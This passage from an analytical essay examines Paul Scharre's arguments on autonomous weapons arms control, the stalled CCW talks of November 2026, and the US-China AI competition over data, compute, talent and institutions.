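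In Ukraine, both armies attack soldiers with small drones, and both jam the drones and hunt their operators. Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, explains that this makes autonomy so valuable because a drone that needs no communications link has no operator to kill and no signal to jam, so the enemy has to find and destroy the drone itself.

### Why some weapons bans hold

In the same essay, Scharre calls attempts to ban autonomous weapons entirely "likely futile" because their military value is too great. He also says a ban is meaningless without the major military powers. Much of the evidence for this view is historical. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and conclude that success depends on how desirable and feasible a restriction is.

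Desirability depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible people think it is. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons because they are so much more useful. The medieval popes' ban on using crossbows against Christians failed because crossbows worked. But states do sometimes give up useful weapons. Gas still has some military value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks.

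Whether a limit on a weapon is feasible depends on how clear the line is, whether armies can keep to it in practice, whether they can tell if others are doing so, and how many countries have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. The narrow ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombers allowed the weapons but restricted their targets, and they collapsed in war. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the United States declared unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

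Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter very little. States comply mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. The complicated missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are an exception to the rule about simplicity, but only two countries had to agree, and the treaties limited what they built and deployed in peacetime.

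Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these tests. They are useful, many countries can build them, and governments don't agree on what they are. Compliance is also very hard to check, since a drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that doesn't. Even if inspectors approved the software, the owner could update it after they left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting things that outsiders can see. For example, states worried about swarms that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. It is hard to imagine an army agreeing to that now, when there are tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine.

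### Five narrower measures

Scharre's 2024 essay proposes five measures that governments could adopt together or separately:

1. A principle of minimum human involvement. Before authorising an attack, a person would need enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. States could also agree to limit where, for how long and against what an autonomous weapon may operate.
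2. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
3. Shared methods for testing military AI, so that it causes fewer accidents.
4. An agreement among nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.
5. "Rules of the road" for autonomous drones, on the model of the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous incidents between the American and Soviet navies.

The last of these is meant for encounters short of war. In 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American drone over the Black Sea and made it crash. A person was controlling that drone and could decide how to respond, whereas an autonomous drone programmed to fire back would have fired.

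Scharre supports all five and does not rank them, although he calls nuclear control an easy starting point. The first is closest to his general approach. In remarks to the UN, Scharre (2017) urged states to work out why they want humans involved in the use of force, and to let the answer guide them as the technology changes. He distrusts rules that describe a technology, because they go out of date. For example, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas in 1899, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters on the ground.

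The principle of human involvement, however, looks like the weakest of the five by the standards of Scharre's own 2022 study. It allows a weapon under some conditions and forbids it under others, as the failed rules for submarines did. An enemy also cannot see how much a commander knew before authorising an attack. A rule about behaviour at sea is much easier to check, because other ships can watch what a drone does. Human control of nuclear weapons is almost impossible to verify, but this may not matter much because, as Scharre points out, a country that thinks automated launch is unwise will avoid it whatever its rivals do.

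Scharre's proposed ban on weapons that target people sets the clearest limit. He argues that software will struggle to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a real surrender from a fake one, and that the harm would far exceed the military value. He may be right about the harm, but the claim about military value was easier to believe in 2016. If the reports of Ukrainian drones attacking soldiers near Bakhmut are true, at least one army has found a use for such weapons when it cannot rely on a communications link.

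### The case for a treaty

The best argument for a broad treaty comes from the history of landmines. The law of war already allowed armies to use mines only with precautions, such as marking minefields and recording where they were. Many armies skipped the precautions and scattered mines from the air, which left millions in the ground after the fighting ended. Campaigners concluded that most armies would not use mines responsibly, even if a careful one could, and they won a treaty banning them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons expect armies to misuse those weapons in the same way. Scharre set out this argument in the Future of Life Institute interview and called it "pretty reasonable and defensible".

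There is also a moral case, which does not depend on machines making mistakes. It holds that a person should weigh the value of a life before taking it, even an enemy soldier's. In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre describes a little girl who was scouting for enemy fighters when he served in Afghanistan. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a robot that followed the law of war would have. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on their own people, as some did when communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, and a dictator with autonomous weapons would not face that risk.

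Some lawyers go further and argue that these weapons are already unlawful. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* holds that features of fully autonomous weapons make them inherently illegal and unethical, and that nobody may reinterpret existing standards to allow them. The essay also disputes two common objections to a ban, that machines could obey the rules better than people do and that the weapons are coming whether or not states ban them.

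Scharre takes both objections seriously. In the Second World War, bombers devastated whole cities partly because they could not accurately target individual factories, and guided bombs have since made it possible to kill far fewer civilians. He thinks AI could help armies that want to spare civilians continue that trend, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. On inevitability, he told the Carnegie Council that AI is too widely available for anyone to take it away from the armies that would abuse it.

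He is more sympathetic to the moral case. He thinks people should bear some responsibility for killing in war, but as a veteran he insists that others acknowledge the trauma, which falls on a small number of soldiers even though the whole country decides to go to war. He also asks what kind of society could fight a war without anyone sleeping uneasily afterwards.

Scharre's practical objections are strong, but he doesn't fully answer the landmine argument, which is that armies ignore complicated conditions in wartime. His own study of past agreements found much the same. That is a reason to prefer a simple prohibition, even one that covers only some autonomous weapons, to a principle with conditions attached.

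### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 126 member countries can block one. Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations that campaigns for a treaty, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

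In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) clearly favours a treaty but gives a detailed account of the drafting that followed. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around all the operative parts of the text to mark them as still in dispute. Supporters then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

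At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. Either Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules.

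In 2024 Scharre called the CCW's consensus rule "a recipe for dysfunction" and described Russian and American opposition as fatal to a ban. The outcome of the conference supports both points. But the draft that failed combined prohibitions with restrictions, so it assumed that some autonomous weapons would remain legal, which is close to what Scharre himself recommends. Stop Killer Robots describes its goal as new law "to ensure human control over force", which is close to his first measure. Russia would not commit to negotiating even a partial ban, so a narrower rule is not necessarily easier to get.

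The conference did not test Scharre's claim that a ban is meaningless without the major powers. Supporters could still write a treaty outside the CCW, for instance through the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. The landmine treaty is an awkward precedent for his claim, because he and Lamberth count it among the bans that have largely succeeded, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

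## What does he think decides the AI competition between the United States and China?

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) argues that the United States and China are competing over four things in AI, which are data, compute, talent and institutions. By institutions he means the organisations that turn the other three into something useful.

In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre said he had wanted to find the modern equivalents of coal, steel and oil, which became measures of national power once countries industrialised. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) illustrates the stakes with shares of world manufacturing output. In 1790 China had roughly a third and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%. He expects AI to have similarly large effects, but calls this a hypothesis.

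Scharre leaves algorithms off the list, although every AI system needs them, because he thinks they spread too quickly to give any country a lasting advantage. He told 80,000 Hours that this could change if the leading labs stopped publishing and guarded their methods as drug companies do.

### Data

AI systems learn by finding patterns in data, so a company with more suitable data can build better ones. Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review of the book, writes that Scharre thinks the quality of data matters more than the quantity. Earlier in the review, however, Siddarth lists China's ability to collect and use more data among the reasons for Scharre's concern. This seems to attribute to him the common assumption that the need for data favours China, which has 1.4 billion people and a government that cares little for their privacy.

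Scharre almost certainly thinks the Chinese lead is overstated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from early 2023, he pointed out that a company learns from its own users, wherever they live. Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users, while the Chinese app WeChat had 1.2 billion. Apart from TikTok, Chinese companies had struggled to find users abroad. At home, the Communist Party restricts what companies may do with consumer data, partly to keep its spying powers to itself.

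Data collected for one purpose may be useless for another. A large collection of Chinese faces helps a company recognise Chinese faces, but it does not help train an AI to fly a fighter jet.

By October 2025, when Rodriguez recorded the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre called data "more of a wash, probably". A more precise comparison is hard because nobody can count useful data as they can chips. Chinese models were close behind American ones in late 2026, which suggests that neither country is badly short of data but doesn't show which has more.

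### Compute

Scharre thought in 2023 that the United States had a "commanding lead" in compute. Training a model like the one behind ChatGPT took thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. China was importing over $400 billion worth of chips a year. Neither China nor the United States made the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan made about 90% of them but relied on American technology, so Washington could restrict what the factories made for Chinese customers.

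The machines that make chips give even more leverage. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control 90% of the market for them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the ones needed for the most advanced chips. If the three countries cooperate, China can neither buy the best chips nor easily learn to make them.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that he supported the limits on equipment but had "some concerns" about those on chips. He didn't elaborate, but the book offers a likely reason. According to Siddarth, it recommends keeping China dependent on foreign chips, and a Chinese company that can't buy from the American designer Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

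Four years later, Huawei was still far behind. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They worked out from the rooftop cooling units how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were there.

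They estimated that the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, but the gap is still large, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

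National figures also suggest that China's main problem is chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one does less. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Buildings and power constrain China much less. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap.

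China's best AI models are closer to the leading ones than its shortage of compute would suggest. Scharre said in 2023 that without the hardware China "simply can't compete" at the most advanced level. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers.) Raschka measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed ones had already reached. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about four months for open-weight models in general.

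These findings are compatible because companies need compute both to train a model and to run it. A country with few chips can concentrate them in a handful of labs, borrow published methods, and train a model close to the best. Running that model for hundreds of millions of people takes chips for as long as they keep using it. China's shortage probably limits how much AI it can use more than it limits the quality of its best model. Raschka's comparison also leaves out any stronger models that American labs have not released.

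The 93 days also don't show what China could do without American chips, because the US government has repeatedly changed its policy on selling them. According to testimony by David Feith, published by the Hudson Institute, the Trump administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them in July. In December it also approved the more powerful H200. The government takes a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales, according to CNAS (2026).

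Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the softer American stance to fear of China's export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. This fits well with Scharre's account of supply chains as a source of power, though he mostly describes the United States using that power against China.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre still thought the United States had a massive advantage in compute, but he said this would not hold "if we just sell those chips to China". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI further. Kimi's results support that argument, and Scharre's 2023 claim that China couldn't compete without the hardware now looks too strong.

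### Talent

Scharre argues that the United States leads in AI talent because top researchers choose to live there. He said in 2023 that most of the world's top AI researchers came from China but tended to leave. Over half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90% of those who did a PhD there stayed. According to Publishers Weekly's 2022 review of *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre credits leading American universities and tech companies with attracting them, and he wants more funding for universities.

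The United States has about 330 million people, so it would be at a disadvantage if each country relied only on the talent it produced itself. Scharre proposes recruiting from the world's 8 billion people instead. He admits this risks espionage, since China runs over 200 programmes to recruit scientists and bring knowledge home. He wants better screening and more investigations, but thinks cutting off the flow of Chinese students would be one of the biggest mistakes the United States could make.

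By October 2025 he described American immigration policy as "shooting ourselves in the foot". The harm may take years to show up in figures like the 90%, because a student put off today would not have finished a PhD until about 2031. China may also be able to compete without keeping most of its best researchers. The team behind Kimi got to within about three months of the best closed models even though China, by Scharre's account, loses most of its top researchers.

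### Institutions

CNAS's summary of Scharre's book calls institutions "maybe the most critical" of the four. His favourite example is the aeroplane. Americans invented it, but by the Second World War every great power had aircraft, so the invention gave the United States no meaningful advantage. The advantage came from working out how to use them. The American and Japanese navies learned to fight from aircraft carriers, while Britain, with the same technology, fell behind because of bureaucratic and cultural squabbles within its armed forces.

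Armed forces that find new ways to fight with AI might also gain an advantage. In a simulated dogfight organised by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, an AI built by a small company called Heron Systems beat a human pilot 5 to 0. It won partly by firing head-on as the two aircraft raced towards each other. Human pilots can hardly ever make that shot, and the American military bans it in training because it is so dangerous. An air force that only taught AI to copy its pilots would not have discovered the tactic.

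The Pentagon is badly set up to use such companies. In 1960 it accounted for 36% of the world's spending on research and development, so it could steer technology towards its needs. Its share is now about 3%, and it has to buy AI from private firms through a purchasing system designed for ships and aircraft. One start-up told Scharre that one of its first hires had to be a compliance officer. It later sold itself to the defence contractor General Dynamics, which could afford to meet the compliance requirements. *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes another of the book's examples, a cloud-computing contract called JEDI. The Pentagon proposed it in 2017 and cancelled it in 2021, after supporters and opponents of Amazon each blocked the other side's choice.

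By 2025 Scharre gave institutions even more weight. He told 80,000 Hours that a lead of six to 12 months for American labs over Chinese ones "means nothing" if the US military is five or ten years behind in adopting what the labs build. He called the rivalry a "contest of adoption" and wasn't sure who was ahead. He said China's leaders can move faster, but nobody can easily tell them they are wrong, and gave the country's long Zero COVID policy as an example. He has also heard more caution from Chinese officers than people in Washington expect. The officers want to adopt AI but don't fully trust it, and some talk of keeping humans "above the loop", in a supervisory role.

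*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports Scharre's view of the Pentagon. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that the military mostly uses AI for narrow tasks such as processing intelligence and planning supplies. AI has made American airstrikes in Iran much faster and more numerous, but it has not brought strategic success or changed how the United States fights. Steckler blames an entrenched culture, slow bureaucracy and a degraded industrial base. A total war against an equally strong enemy would lower most of these barriers, but by then it might be too late to retrain forces and rewrite doctrine.

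This is good evidence that institutions hold the American military back. But Scharre's claim about the competition requires that they hold China's military back less, and this is little evidence of that. In 2023 Scharre was fairly unconcerned about whether tech companies would work with the Pentagon. Google had dropped Project Maven, a military AI project, after its employees protested, but he noted that all the major companies, including Google, were working with the military again. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 shows that cooperation is still a problem.

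### What the list leaves out

The LessWrong reviewer finds it odd to call these four things battlegrounds and would call them resources. "Resources" fits data and institutions, since a better-run Pentagon takes nothing away from the Chinese army. "Battleground" suits chips and researchers better, because Washington can deny China chips and a scientist who moves to California is no longer working in Beijing. Scharre called the four "key inputs" when he spoke to the Carnegie Council, so the choice of word matters little.

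A more serious problem is that Scharre's four factors leave out manufacturing, so they explain who can develop good AI better than who can put it into large numbers of drones. Steckler writes that the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese components, and that these don't yet exist. China's hold over rare earths has already affected American policy on chips.

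The reviewer also thinks Scharre underrates how fast AI is improving, and expects advances in the basic technology to matter more in the long run than how well armies use what they already have. In 2025 Scharre held almost the opposite view, because he expects any advance to spread too fast for one country to keep it to itself. The short lag that Raschka measured supports Scharre, but it would be much weaker evidence if one lab made a sudden leap and kept it secret.

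### Surveillance

The LessWrong reviewer estimates that about a quarter of the book describes repression in China. Scharre thinks this belongs in a book about power because the countries that lead in AI will help set the rules for its use. In 2023 he said that China had half of the world's billion surveillance cameras and that 80 countries had bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology. He was most troubled that some of those countries were also copying the laws and norms that go with it.

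Scharre counted roughly 200 cameras in Tiananmen Square on a visit to Beijing, and concluded that they were there more to prevent protests than to identify protesters afterwards. The 80 countries that bought Chinese equipment did so while American labs led in AI research, so a lead in research evidently doesn't settle whose norms spread. Democracies would need to offer something that other governments want to adopt. Siddarth thinks the book falls short here, with too little on the market power of a few AI companies, lost jobs, or how the public could have a say. Scharre did discuss jobs in the 2025 interview, where he said the United States had failed to build adequate safety nets for people hurt by globalisation and would need them for AI.

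### The "AI arms race"

Scharre rejects the phrase "AI arms race", which both campaigners and defence officials use. He points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that AI is not a weapon but a general-purpose technology, like electricity. He also applies a definition by the scholar Michael Wallace, under which an arms race requires two rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race it grows more than 10% and can reach 25%.

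An estimate for 2020 put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that in a year would have added less than 1% to total spending. Scharre has since put the share at about 1%, which he told the Carnegie Council is "not even a priority". The Pentagon now says it wants to become an "AI-first" force, but it would take a newer estimate to know whether its budget has changed to match.

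Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe. Those countries respond, and everyone may end up worse off, even without spending much. This could happen through the pressure to fight at machine speed, or through what he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety, where militaries skip tests to field AI before their rivals do.

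Scharre says a military programme can take decades and still rush essential testing. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

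AI needs especially demanding tests because it can fail in ways its designers never thought to check. A DARPA manager told Scharre about a system that engineers had spent a week training to detect Marines walking around. The engineers then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one crept under a cardboard box, and another walked up disguised as a fir tree.

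Scharre's main remedy is for each country to test its own systems properly and show others that it is doing so. He also wants officials to stop talking about an arms race, because such talk encourages rivals to take shortcuts. In 2025 he worried that China's military might take more risks because it feels behind, or because Xi Jinping has ordered it to deploy something. He admitted to TIME that his concern about accidents is a minority view among national-security officials, who tend to prioritize staying ahead. Steckler also warns against gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity, and argues that troops will use AI widely only if they trust it.

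Publishers Weekly called the book "levelheaded", and Bunker (2023), in *Book Review*, recommended it to military professionals. Other reviewers thought it would make the rivalry worse. The LessWrong reviewer accuses Scharre of steering the United States towards war with China, but that is hard to reconcile with his wish to welcome Chinese scientists and cooperate on safety. Siddarth makes a better criticism. The book avoids the term "arms race" but says that the United States is "locked in a race" to lead in AI, and Siddarth argues that changing the label does little to change how countries in a race behave.

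Scharre once made much the same point himself. In a Foreign Affairs article excerpted by CNAS (2019), he wrote that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe AI, not that it would fall behind. By 2023 he was warning about falling behind as well. His 2021 article suggests he would reconcile the two concerns by having the United States keep competing, as it does in space and nuclear weapons, while trying to make the competition safer.

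His more recent view that a few months' lead hardly matters should give labs less reason to cut corners to gain one. But if the two countries are really competing over adoption, the pressure to cut corners shifts to the armed forces, which have to decide when a system is ready for use. Scharre most fears that people will skip the tests at that stage.
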